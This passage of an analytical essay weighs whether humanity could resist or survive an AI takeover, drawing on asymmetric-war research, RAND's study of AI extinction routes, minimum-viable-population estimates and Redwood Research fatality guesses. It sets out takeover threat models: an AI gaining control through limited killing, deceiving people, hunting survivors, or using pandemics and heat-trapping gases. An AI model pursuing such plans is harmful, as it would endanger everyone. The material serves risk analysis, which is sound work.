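The third row has fewer workers, but that does not mean less work, because each would work faster. A worker-year also contains more hours than a year of human employment, since the AI workers never sleep. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 830,000 years to match the hours in the first row.

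The number of workers that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took three months, the same computers could run about 760,000, and a company with ten times as many computers could run 7.6 million. This estimate leaves out several difficulties. Long documents take extra computing, chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one, and the company would have to stop using its computers for anything else. The estimate also leaves out factors that would raise the total, such as the computing that developers use for further training after the model has learned from its 20 trillion tokens.

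Given these inputs, the first company to build an expert-level AI would get a workforce the size of a very large corporation's, or perhaps a small country's, which is far smaller than the world's population. Karnofsky's conclusion could still come true, depending on how many more computers people built afterwards and how much more efficient the models became. Both would take time, and building more computers would also require factories.

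### A genius is not a society

Grace's main objection is that people owe their power to society far more than to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob benefits from the knowledge and tools that other people have built up, and from the systems that let millions of people work together.

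So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo all of humanity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, working on it. Grace adds that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule over them, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and people could refuse to give an AI any of them.

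Grace doubts the objection that humans are too similar in ability for comparisons between them to tell us much about a superintelligence. The gap between the best and worst human chess players is about 2,000 rating points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. But her comparisons are all between humans, except the one between elephants and gnats, and elephants don't plan how to defeat gnats.

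A better answer is that an AI workforce would be a society whose members could read most of what humanity has written down. Grace herself thinks AI would probably be better than people at taking in information and coordinating, and she accepts that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. Her objection, though strong against a single clever program, is much weaker against Karnofsky's population of AIs. The example's 190,000 worker-years are comparable to the labour of the Manhattan Project, but most of that project's workers built and ran its plants, which AIs without bodies could not have done.

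Grace also argues that the right comparison is between an AI and people who have AI tools. If the tools keep up, no AI need ever be far ahead of the people using them. The contest between managers and AI models provides some evidence against this. The University of Michigan reports that adding human judgements to the AI's predictions made them less accurate. That was one narrow task, but it suggests that people who want the full benefit of their tools may have to stop checking them, which is risky if they can't be sure the tools won't help the opposing AI.

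### Experiments, factories and permission

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by the technology. They criticise the belief that a superintelligence would simply overcome every obstacle. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as the start of the analysis and ask whether trials could be made faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned whether capability leads to power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

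Clinical trials are slow partly because regulators insist on safety and partly because bodies take time to respond to a drug. A hostile AI could ignore the regulators, and it would not have to persuade hospitals to change their habits. Much of what slows the lawful use of AI would therefore not slow an attack. These delays could still matter before an attack, because an AI that companies and armies have been slow to adopt will control less when the conflict starts.

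The physical delays are harder to avoid. MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times faster does not mean developing technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that was 100 times faster would not make a trip to the shops 100 times shorter. In a hypothetical project, human engineers need ten years to develop a weapon, with eight years for thinking and two for tests and construction. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes seven hours, but the tests and construction still take two years, so the whole project goes only about five times faster.

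MIRI replies that good thinkers need fewer tests. Google's programmers try out several designs a day because each trial costs little, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because launches are expensive. MIRI argues that a fast enough mind would take the second approach to everything. This reply is convincing where people already know the relevant laws well, as they do for the path of a spacecraft. It is less convincing for living cells or the behaviour of a frightened government, where a simulation can only be as good as the knowledge that goes into it.

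MIRI also expects a superintelligence to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, because they can run experiments and build things much faster than large equipment can. That might greatly shorten the later stages. But somebody has to make the first ones with ordinary laboratory equipment, at ordinary speed, and until then the AI has to get people to do the work or use robots that people have built.

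Physical bottlenecks therefore matter most before an AI has factories of its own. A self-sufficient superintelligence would already have them, and could keep building while people tried to work out what it was doing. How long people would have before then depends on how quickly AI improves. One commenter on MIRI's essay complained that its confidence depends on very fast progress, and asked about a possible three-year period in which people could work with AI of nearly human ability. That would give people time to study such systems and prepare defences with their help, though the AIs could use the time too.

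## The resistance argument: how often weaker sides have won wars

Supporters of the resistance argument point out that overwhelming power has often failed to win wars. France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 to fight the Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, and lost. The United States later sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam and also withdrew without winning. Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, used these figures to ask why industrial countries that had conquered much of Asia and Africa with small forces were losing to the same peoples a few decades later, despite sending large ones.

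### The side with less at stake

The Vietnamese could not invade France or America, and Mack thinks this explains a great deal. The war was total for the insurgents, because a foreign army occupied their country, but limited for the outside power, because losing would not endanger its own country.

In a total war, a government can put the fighting before everything else, as Britain did when it suspended elections during the Second World War. In a limited war, it has to weigh the military's needs against those of schools, hospitals and taxpayers. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, the American troops in Vietnam were only about a quarter of one per cent of the US population. The country could have sent many more, but politics ruled that out.

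Insurgents in this position need to survive and keep adding to the enemy's burdens, but they don't need to destroy its army. Henry Kissinger, whom Mack quotes, wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". Casualties, conscription and higher taxes make more people in the enemy's country ask what the war is for, and the quarrel over the war gets in the way of everything else the government wants to do. On the ground, if the occupier spreads its troops out to hold territory, guerrillas can attack them a few at a time, but if it concentrates them, it leaves territory unguarded. More troops would solve that problem but make the political one at home worse.

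The Algerian war shows that battles may do little to decide a war's outcome. When the rebellion against French rule began in 1954, France's interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that the only negotiation was war. The French army broke the rebels' network in the capital in 1957, partly by torturing prisoners, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. Yet by 1962 President Charles de Gaulle had granted all their original demands, and most French voters supported him.

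Mack expected dictatorships to have the same problem, though the arguments would take place within the ruling elite. Portugal is an example. In April 1974, after Mack wrote his article but before it appeared, Portuguese officers tired of the wars in Africa overthrew their government, and Portugal gave up its African colonies within two years.

### Matched and mismatched strategies

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) accepts that strong countries sometimes lose patience but doubts that their power makes them care less about winning. For example, Britain persuaded itself in 1899 that the safety of its route to India depended on controlling two small Boer republics, and American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. He also objects that if a given imbalance of power always produced the same imbalance of interest, weak sides should have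 won about as often in every period, but they have won more and more often over time.

He thinks the outcome depends mainly on which combination of strategies the two sides use. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by defeating its armed forces. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The strong side, which he assumes is the attacker, can choose a conventional attack, which is direct, or barbarism, which is indirect. Barbarism is his term for systematically violating the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians. The weak side can choose a conventional defence, which is direct, or guerrilla warfare, which is indirect.

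These choices give four pairings. Arreguín-Toft expects the strong side to win two of them. When a conventional attack meets a conventional defence, nothing shields the weak side from the other's greater power, so it should lose quickly. When the strong side uses barbarism against guerrillas, it attacks the population that feeds and hides them. He expects the weak side to win the two mismatched pairings. Guerrillas can avoid a conventional army for years if they have somewhere safe to retreat to and people willing to support them, and the army's firepower kills bystanders, which turns more people against it. Bombing civilians whose army is fighting conventionally tends to harden their resolve, as German bombing did in London.

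Mismatched wars favour the weak because they take a long time. A government with an overwhelming advantage expects to win soon and tells its people so. When victory does not come, the government must escalate at greater expense or look incompetent. The political pressure that Mack described can then build. In Arreguín-Toft's view, this pressure matters only when victory is unexpectedly delayed, which is why many strong countries win small wars before anybody at home has time to object.

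### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft tested this on wars fought between 1800 and 1998, most of them from the Correlates of War project, a standard catalogue of armed conflicts. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the strong side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's.

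The measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, so five to one is less extreme than it sounds. A country with a little over three times its enemy's population and soldiers would reach that ratio after halving. Some wars were far more unequal. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam, which gives a ratio of about 50 to one after halving. With allies included, he puts it at 53 to one.

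Weak sides won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. They won 24 per cent of the wars in which both sides' strategies matched and 63 per cent of those in which they did not, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Mismatched wars also lasted longer, as the theory predicts, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69. However, one coding rule raises the weak side's share of wins by counting stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side.

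He studied Vietnam in more detail because it seemed the best case for Mack's theory. He divided the American part of the war into four overlapping struggles, which happened to cover all four pairings.

| Struggle | American strategy | Opposing strategy | Who won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | United States |
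| Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas, 1965–73 | Direct | Indirect | Guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement and the killing of guerrilla leaders, 1965–73 | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

All four results agree with the theory, although Arreguín-Toft had some freedom in deciding what counted as a separate struggle and who had won it. The fourth is the most doubtful, because the resettlement programme was a disaster. Corrupt officials stole the supplies, and many displaced villagers went over to the guerrillas. He still counts the struggle as a win for the United States because of the Phoenix programme, which targeted the guerrillas' leaders.

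The North also had an advantage that the force ratio doesn't measure. It had one army trained for open battle and another for guerrilla war, so it could shift its effort from one to the other when the Americans were winning. After heavy losses in 1968, it cut back the fighting and waited. Arreguín-Toft thinks the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but American public opinion had turned and the last combat troops left within four years.

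Adrien Schu, in a review published by the French Ministry of Defence, thinks this concedes the argument. He reasons that if the Vietnamese had already lost on the battlefield, the war must have been decided by which side was more willing to go on, as Mack had said. The two theories are more compatible than Schu suggests. Guerrilla warfare kept the Vietnamese from being crushed, but they also needed an enemy that would eventually tire, which guerrilla warfare did not provide.

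### How much rests on 22 wars

The 63 per cent figure best supports hopes of resistance, but it comes from only 22 mismatched wars. The table in Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, which Schu reproduces, also includes 151 matched wars.

| | Wars | Share won by the weak side | Wins for the weak side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched strategies | 151 | 23.2% | 35 |
| Mismatched strategies | 22 | 63.6% | 14 |
| Both | 173 | 28.3% | 49 |

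Five in seven of the weak side's victories therefore came in wars that the theory predicted it would lose. These include some of the most famous guerrilla victories. The list of cases at the end of the 2001 article classifies Algeria, the French war in Indochina, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Vietnam as matched wars, although a footnote in the same article describes Vietnam as mismatched.

The weak side won only 14 of the mismatched wars, so a few debatable entries make a large difference. Arreguín-Toft lists the Yakima War of 1855–58, in what is now Washington State, as a loss for the United States, but it ended with the Yakima defeated and confined to a reservation. He counts East Timor as a win for the weak side in 1975, the year Indonesia invaded and began an occupation that lasted until 1999. He also counts the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka as a weak-side win, but he follows it only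 to 1990, and the government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009. If these three were counted as wins for the strong side, the weak side's share would fall from 64 to 50 per cent. That is still about twice its share of matched wars, but the 64 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of a future resistance movement's odds.

Many of the other 35 victories have little to do with resistance to occupation. Roughly half came in wars between regular armies, such as Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 and Israel's victory in the Six-Day War of 1967. Some of the winners were weak only in numbers. The measure of power ignores technology, so China counts as the strong side in the Second Opium War, which it lost to Britain and France, and in 1894–95, when it lost to Japan. In both wars, a smaller but better-equipped force beat a larger one. In a conflict with an AI, they would be evidence for the capability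 argument, yet they are counted in the 30 per cent that people quote in favour of resistance.

Combatants also choose their strategies, which makes it hard to tell whether a strategy caused the outcome. Guerrilla warfare needs refuge and popular support, so the groups that adopt it may be those that already had a good chance of holding out. A movement without those advantages could not expect the same results from the same tactics.

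### Why weak sides began to win more often

According to Arreguín-Toft's book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, weak sides won about 12 per cent of unequal wars between 1800 and 1849, 20 per cent between 1850 and 1899, 35 per cent between 1900 and 1949, and 51 per cent between 1950 and 1999. He attributes the rise to more wars in which the two sides' strategies were mismatched. After Mao Zedong's victory in China, rebels elsewhere copied his guerrilla methods, while the great powers built tank armies for a war in Europe.

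Mismatched wars rose from about 6 per cent of all wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 per cent in the second half of the twentieth, but this explains only a small part of weak sides' growing success. If weak sides had always won 23 per cent of matched wars and 64 per cent of mismatched ones, the change in the mix would have raised their overall success rate from about 26 to 32 per cent. It actually rose from 12 to 51 per cent. Schu noticed the same problem within matched wars, where weak sides won 7 per cent in 1800–49 and 32 per cent after 1950, so something besides the pairing of strategies must have changed.

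Paul MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that incumbents came to win less often because of political changes. He looks at colonial wars, where this decline is especially clear, and rejects explanations based on how either side fought, including Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's view that modern armies rely too much on vehicles. Nineteenth-century empires had firm political support at home, little interference from other powers, plenty of local collaborators and the freedom to pick their battles, which gave them time to recover from defeats and try again. By the middle of the twentieth century, the public at home was apathetic, the superpowers were hostile to colonial rule, collaborators were disappearing, and colonial governments had fewer options. Colonies had also become less profitable, and fewer people thought them legitimate.

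If MacDonald is right, the post-1945 record is a poor guide to resisting an AI, because conditions in that period were unusually good for weaker sides. An AI that had taken over most of the world would be more like an empire of the 1880s. It would have no voters to lose patience, might have no rival power to restrain it, and could choose when to fight. It might also find collaborators, as Cortés did. When empires had those advantages, weaker sides still won between an eighth and a fifth of their wars, but that total includes victories by regular armies as well as by guerrillas.

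### What the winners won

In most of the victories that supporters of resistance cite, the stronger side went home. Mack stresses that the insurgents had no means of defeating the great powers militarily. France and the United States kept their armies, their factories and their own territory, and could have gone on fighting. The Vietnamese government estimated in 1995 that about three million of its people had died in the American war, compared with about 58,000 Americans. Despite these losses, the Vietnamese regained control of their country, and the United States gave up little that it needed by leaving.

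The record looks worse for weaker sides when the stronger side wants something it can take by force. Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist, studied the use of force abroad since 1945 by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The University of Georgia reports that they failed to achieve their aims in 39 per cent of their conflicts with weaker opponents. She found that the outcome depended most on how far their aims required the opponent's cooperation. According to her Scholars Strategy Network profile, major powers succeeded 75 per cent of the time when they could achieve their aims by "brute force", and the intervention lasted 15 months on average. When they needed the other side to comply, they succeeded less than half the time and took 36 months. According to UNC Public Policy's summary, she found in her later book that strong states almost always succeed when they send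 ground forces directly to seize territory.

The American war in Afghanistan shows the difference between removing a government and building one. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The Americans then spent almost twenty years trying to build a government that Afghans would support and defend, but it collapsed as American forces left.

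The success of resistance would therefore depend heavily on the AI's aims. If it wanted people to work for it or obey its laws, it would need their compliance, and they could keep making control difficult for as long as it lasted. If it only wanted their land, minerals and power stations, its task would be closer to those that strong states usually complete. A population might become impossible to govern and still fail to keep an AI out of the places it wanted.

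### An opponent with nowhere to go home to

An AI that shares the planet with people has no distant homeland to withdraw to. Mack discusses a similar case, that of white settlers in Algeria or Rhodesia, who stood to lose their position and perhaps their homes if they were defeated. He expected them to be "a more formidable enemy" than a far stronger country overseas, because almost nothing would restrain them from using force. Once settlers break with their mother country, both sides are fighting for survival, and he no longer counts the conflict as asymmetric.

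A withdrawal is worth much less to the weaker side when the stronger side lives nearby and is getting stronger, as two of the three wars between the United States and the Sioux in Arreguín-Toft's list show. The Sioux won the war that ended in 1868, when the US Army abandoned its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. But the Americans had moved back only a few hundred miles. They wanted the land, their numbers were growing, and within a decade they returned and defeated the Sioux.

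White settler minorities did lose power in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994, after guerrilla campaigns, foreign sanctions and long internal unrest. Both economies depended on black workers, who could strike. In most of Australia and the United States, settlers needed indigenous labour much less, and the indigenous peoples did not regain control of their countries. An AI workforce that relied on human electricians and miners would be more like the white minority in South Africa, while a self-sufficient superintelligence would be more like the settlers in Australia.

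Wearing down the stronger side might also fail against an AI. Mack's great powers gave up because their own citizens disagreed about the war and did not want to die in it. A single AI with settled aims would have no anti-war movement and would not grieve over lost machines. In Arreguín-Toft's theory, delay also hurts the strong side because it expected to win quickly, but an AI that forecasts well might expect a long war and prepare for it. Delay might even help the AI. The Americans were not much stronger in 1973 than in 1965, but an AI that kept improving its methods and building factories could be far stronger after eight years.

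Resistance could still be useful despite these differences. Every adversary has other uses for its resources, so an AI might stop trying to hold a region if doing so took too many of them. If there were many AIs with different aims, they could quarrel over whether to keep committing those resources, much as politicians do. Delay could also help people before an AI controlled much industry, because they might use the time to find the machines it ran on and shut them down.

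Against rogue agents, people would instead be the stronger side, and the agents would have to hide and avoid open confrontation, like guerrillas. The AI could then win by avoiding defeat, as weaker sides have done, although people would have more reason to persist than the French had in Algeria, because they would have nowhere to withdraw to.

A population resisting a self-sufficient superintelligence could hope for less than the Vietnamese won. The AI might decide that some mountains or islands were not worth clearing and leave the people there alone. They would survive, and perhaps keep up some organised opposition, but the AI would still control the rest of the world and could take their land whenever it wanted.

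## The survival argument: why killing everyone would be hard

An AI that had defeated every army and government would still not have killed everyone. About 8.3 billion people live in almost every climate on Earth, many of them far from any city. The survival argument is that humans are too numerous, scattered and adaptable for any enemy to wipe out, even one that wins. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, a catastrophe that caused extinction would have to kill virtually everybody in all those environments, leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and do so despite people's efforts to respond.

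Humans have a good record of surviving natural hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that such hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping people out in any given year. The estimate does not cover deliberate attempts to kill everyone.

### RAND's search for a way to do it

The most detailed case for survival is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as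 extinction.

They examined three routes, beginning with nuclear war. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of them, the blasts would miss many people, the fallout would not cover all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people, though other modellers expect much less smoke and a milder famine. Even in the worse forecast, some 3 billion people survive.

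Disease worried the team more. They thought an AI could in principle cause a pandemic that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off when they saw what was happening, because the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team could not determine how likely this was and did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025). The worst precedent is the series of epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but Indigenous Americans number in the tens of millions today.

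The third route was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. The team thought carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they could not see clearly what part AI would play in it. Being scattered gives people some protection from bombs and infections, which have to reach them place by place, but none from a change to the whole atmosphere.

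The RAND researchers think an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI missing any of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

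The last requirement would probably stop rogue agents or an AI workforce from killing everyone. Either might kill a great many people, but the machines would start to fail as society collapsed, probably long before everyone was dead. A self-sufficient superintelligence meets the requirement by definition, so the survival argument is much weaker against it.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it. The hypothesis he tested was fairly easy to defend, because even a quite likely route to extinction would not disprove it unless the route was conclusive. Still, one of the three routes came close to overturning it.

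### How few people are enough

A disease or war that killed 99.9 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave 8.3 million, slightly fewer than live in Switzerland. If it killed 99.99 per cent, 830,000 would survive. Whether so few could recover depends partly on the minimum viable population, the smallest population likely to last.

Published estimates of the smallest group that could survive range from about a hundred people to several thousand, partly because researchers measure different things. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compared the hours of work a Mars colony would need with the hours its members could supply. Larger groups have an advantage because they can share buildings and tools, and the colony became viable at 110 people. Another team, whose work Salotti cites, simulated many generations of a small isolated group and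 put the minimum at 98. *Mars Colonization* quotes an estimate of at least 5,000 for long-term survival on another planet. Unlike settlers on Mars, survivors on Earth would already have breathable air.

Biologists who study endangered animals often start from the "50/500 rule", under which a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. Real populations usually have to be about ten times larger, so the rule implies roughly 500 and 5,000 individuals. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* also cites a survey of 102 vertebrate populations, in which the median minimum viable population was 5,816 adults. Some geneticists want to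 double both numbers in the rule (*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*), but others think they are sufficient.

The table compares the survivors of increasingly deadly catastrophes with that median of 5,816.

| Death rate | Survivors | Survivors divided by 5,816 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | 14,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 1,400 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 140 |
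| 99.999% | 83,000 | 14 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 1.4 |

Even if 99.99 per cent of people died, the 830,000 survivors would be plenty to sustain a population, if they could reach each other. Spread evenly over the ice-free land, they would have about 160 square kilometres each. In practice they would live in clusters, some of them too small to last alone.

### Whether the survivors would last

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, studied what might happen to the survivors of a large catastrophe. She expects them to live at first on stored food, which could last between one and ten years, while they learn to farm and fish. She thinks extinction fairly unlikely even if a nuclear winter and biological weapons left only 800,000 people alive. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the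 number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Much of her confidence comes from the number of separate groups. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose that 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups it would be 45 per cent.

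Many people would struggle to live without shops and power stations. Rodriguez mentions Narváez's men, nearly all of whom died in and around Florida while the local people fed themselves. But she estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them already have the skills those men lacked. She also points out that a catastrophe would probably be worse in some places than in others. In 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she rejects the idea that everyone would starve during a ten-year nuclear winter.

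Rodriguez was writing about disasters in general, and an AI that hunted survivors would break her assumption that each group's chance of survival is independent of the others'. A drought in Peru does not make a drought in Siberia more likely, but an enemy that discovered how one group had hidden would find the next more easily. If there were a one in ten chance of something that would kill every group, such as a poisoned atmosphere, the chance of extinction would be at least one in ten however many groups there were.

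### An enemy that stays

Critics of the RAND study similarly object that it treats extinction as something an AI must achieve in a single attack on a working civilisation, when conquerors seldom take power by killing everybody. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. The raid killed at most about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000. If an AI could gain control by killing so small a share of people, it could then take its time killing the rest by whatever means it chose.

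Later events in the Netherlands support the critics. Once the Germans controlled the country, they deported and murdered more than 100,000 Dutch Jews, about three-quarters of the Jewish population. They could do this because they held the railways and had officials to register their victims. Many of the obstacles in the RAND study, such as the need to avoid detection and get human help, would likewise shrink or disappear once an AI was in charge.

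The critics are less fair when they suggest that RAND considered each weapon only by itself. The Sociable quotes a passage in which RAND says that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that none of them had to be almost perfectly lethal. RAND also wrote that an AI would have to pursue isolated communities after a pandemic, and saw this as a serious obstacle. The critics think a victorious AI could do this at leisure.

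Even a slow search could kill all the survivors if it went on long enough. Suppose that 8 million people are hiding in 8,000 groups of 1,000, and each year the AI finds and kills 5 per cent of the remaining groups. After about 175 years, fewer than one group would be left on average. This would take about 40 years if the AI found 20 per cent a year, and about 900 if it found 1 per cent. The survivors could avoid this by forming new groups faster than the AI destroyed existing ones. Small groups have survived genocides by hiding from human enemies for years, but no human enemy has kept searching for centuries.

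People have exterminated less capable animals across large areas. Between 2011 and 2015, a conservation charity cleared the rats from South Georgia, a mountainous island more than 160 kilometres long. No one has done this on a continent or in a large city. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to search much more land for much cleverer targets, who could follow news of the attacks, but it might also have far better machines to search with.

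The critics also object that three researchers cannot list everything a superintelligence might do, and that an AI need not limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. This restates the capability argument and provides no evidence that a fourth route exists, so a defender of RAND can fairly ask for an example.

### Killing people without trying to

The RAND report concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of its three scenarios unless somebody intended it. But humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. North America had several billion passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. Commercial hunting and forest clearing destroyed them, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

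An AI might do the same to people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a superintelligence with no interest in humans would use the energy and materials that keep them alive. If it took most of the sun's light, for example, the Earth would freeze. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes a path to extinction through indifference, in which an AI alters the environment on a large scale to suit its plans.

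Waste heat shows how quickly this might happen. Humans use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's factories started at today's human level, drew on a source such as nuclear fusion, and doubled their energy use every year. After a little over nine years they would be releasing 12,000 terawatts, a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet about as much as six and a half doublings of carbon dioxide. At the 2.5 to 4°C per doubling that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, the planet would eventually warm by roughly 16 to 26°C. No human economy has grown that fast, and solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but if such warming did happen, hiding in the mountains would not help.

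The main reply is that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. In a comment under Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on wildlife they will never see. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore let them live.

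Soares answers that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. He also thinks a superintelligence would have a practical reason to kill people, because they had built one superintelligence and could build a rival. Another commenter replied that guarding people would also take few resources, since even several AI guards per person would use little compared with what it takes to feed that person.

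Ryan Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on these arguments in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. He guesses that if AI takes over, there is about a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies within 300 years, and that on average about half the people alive at the time would be killed. He attributes roughly 15 of the 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, and the rest to AIs that kill people to win or keep power and a few that want people dead.

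Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have some small reason to keep people alive, but he sees ways that reason might fail. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month to spare them. Several AIs racing for resources might each fear falling behind, and Christiano considers such a race the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. One of Greenblatt's readers accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The two estimates differ so widely because nobody has observed the motives of such an AI, which makes its willingness to spare people much harder to estimate than what it would lose by doing so.

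### Alive but not in control

Even the optimists do not expect the survivors of a takeover to govern themselves. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a slight concern for people might wreck the oceans and forests and keep humans in a shelter, which would count as survival. Published odds of "doom" often fail to separate extinction from survival under AI control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who give these odds mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

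Those who escaped into the wilderness would be free in a narrower sense. If 830,000 people increased by 2 per cent a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, they would take more than 460 years to reach 8.3 billion again. For much of that time they would be too few to run modern industries. Ordinary disasters would also endanger them, and the RAND researchers warn that even a viable population could be left so vulnerable that the next catastrophe wiped it out. *Population After a Catastrophe* adds that near-extinction could lock in bad values among the people who rebuilt.

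Unlike survivors of an asteroid impact, survivors of an AI takeover would have to rebuild while the AI held the best land, the mines and the power stations. It could destroy a new city or factory as soon as it noticed one. The Dutch regained their country in 1945 because Allied armies drove the Germans out, and the Lithuanians regained theirs when the Soviet Union broke up. People hiding from a self-sufficient superintelligence could expect no foreign army to rescue them, and the AI might never collapse.

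Wild chimpanzees are already in a similar position. A few hundred thousand remain, mostly in African forests that people have not yet cleared or have chosen to protect. They find their own food and raise their young, but whether they still have a forest in fifty years depends mainly on what people decide.

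## The objection that no historical case is close enough

Some critics think the conquest and resistance arguments both make the mistake of drawing lessons about AI from wars between humans. In every war on record, both sides had the same kind of brain, thought at the same speed, and needed food, water and sleep. An AI would differ from people in all these respects, so on this view we can learn little about fighting one from either the conquistadors or the guerrillas.

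Past wars varied widely in the size of the armies, the quality of the weapons and the distance from home, but the difference in intelligence between the two sides was always close to zero. No study of those wars, however large, can estimate how a big difference would affect the outcome, just as a farmer can't learn how rain affects wheat from fields that all received the same amount of rain.

Speed raises the same problem. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, observes that stirrups, firearms and the atomic bomb all changed warfare but left people making the decisions. If an AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, as MIRI imagines, it would have the equivalent of more than a year to think while a general spent an hour reading a report and issuing an order.

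### Which wars to count

The record also covers a limited range of material power. Arreguín-Toft put the ratio in the American war in Vietnam at 53 to one. If 300,000 wild chimpanzees remain, people outnumber them by nearly 28,000 to one, even without counting weapons. A pattern that holds at fifty to one may break down long before the ratio reaches 28,000 to one.

In *Rage against the Machines*, a study of 286 insurgencies, Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue that Arreguín-Toft selected his wars using an arbitrary threshold, which may have biased his sample. They also object that he pooled conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, whose outcomes may have different causes.

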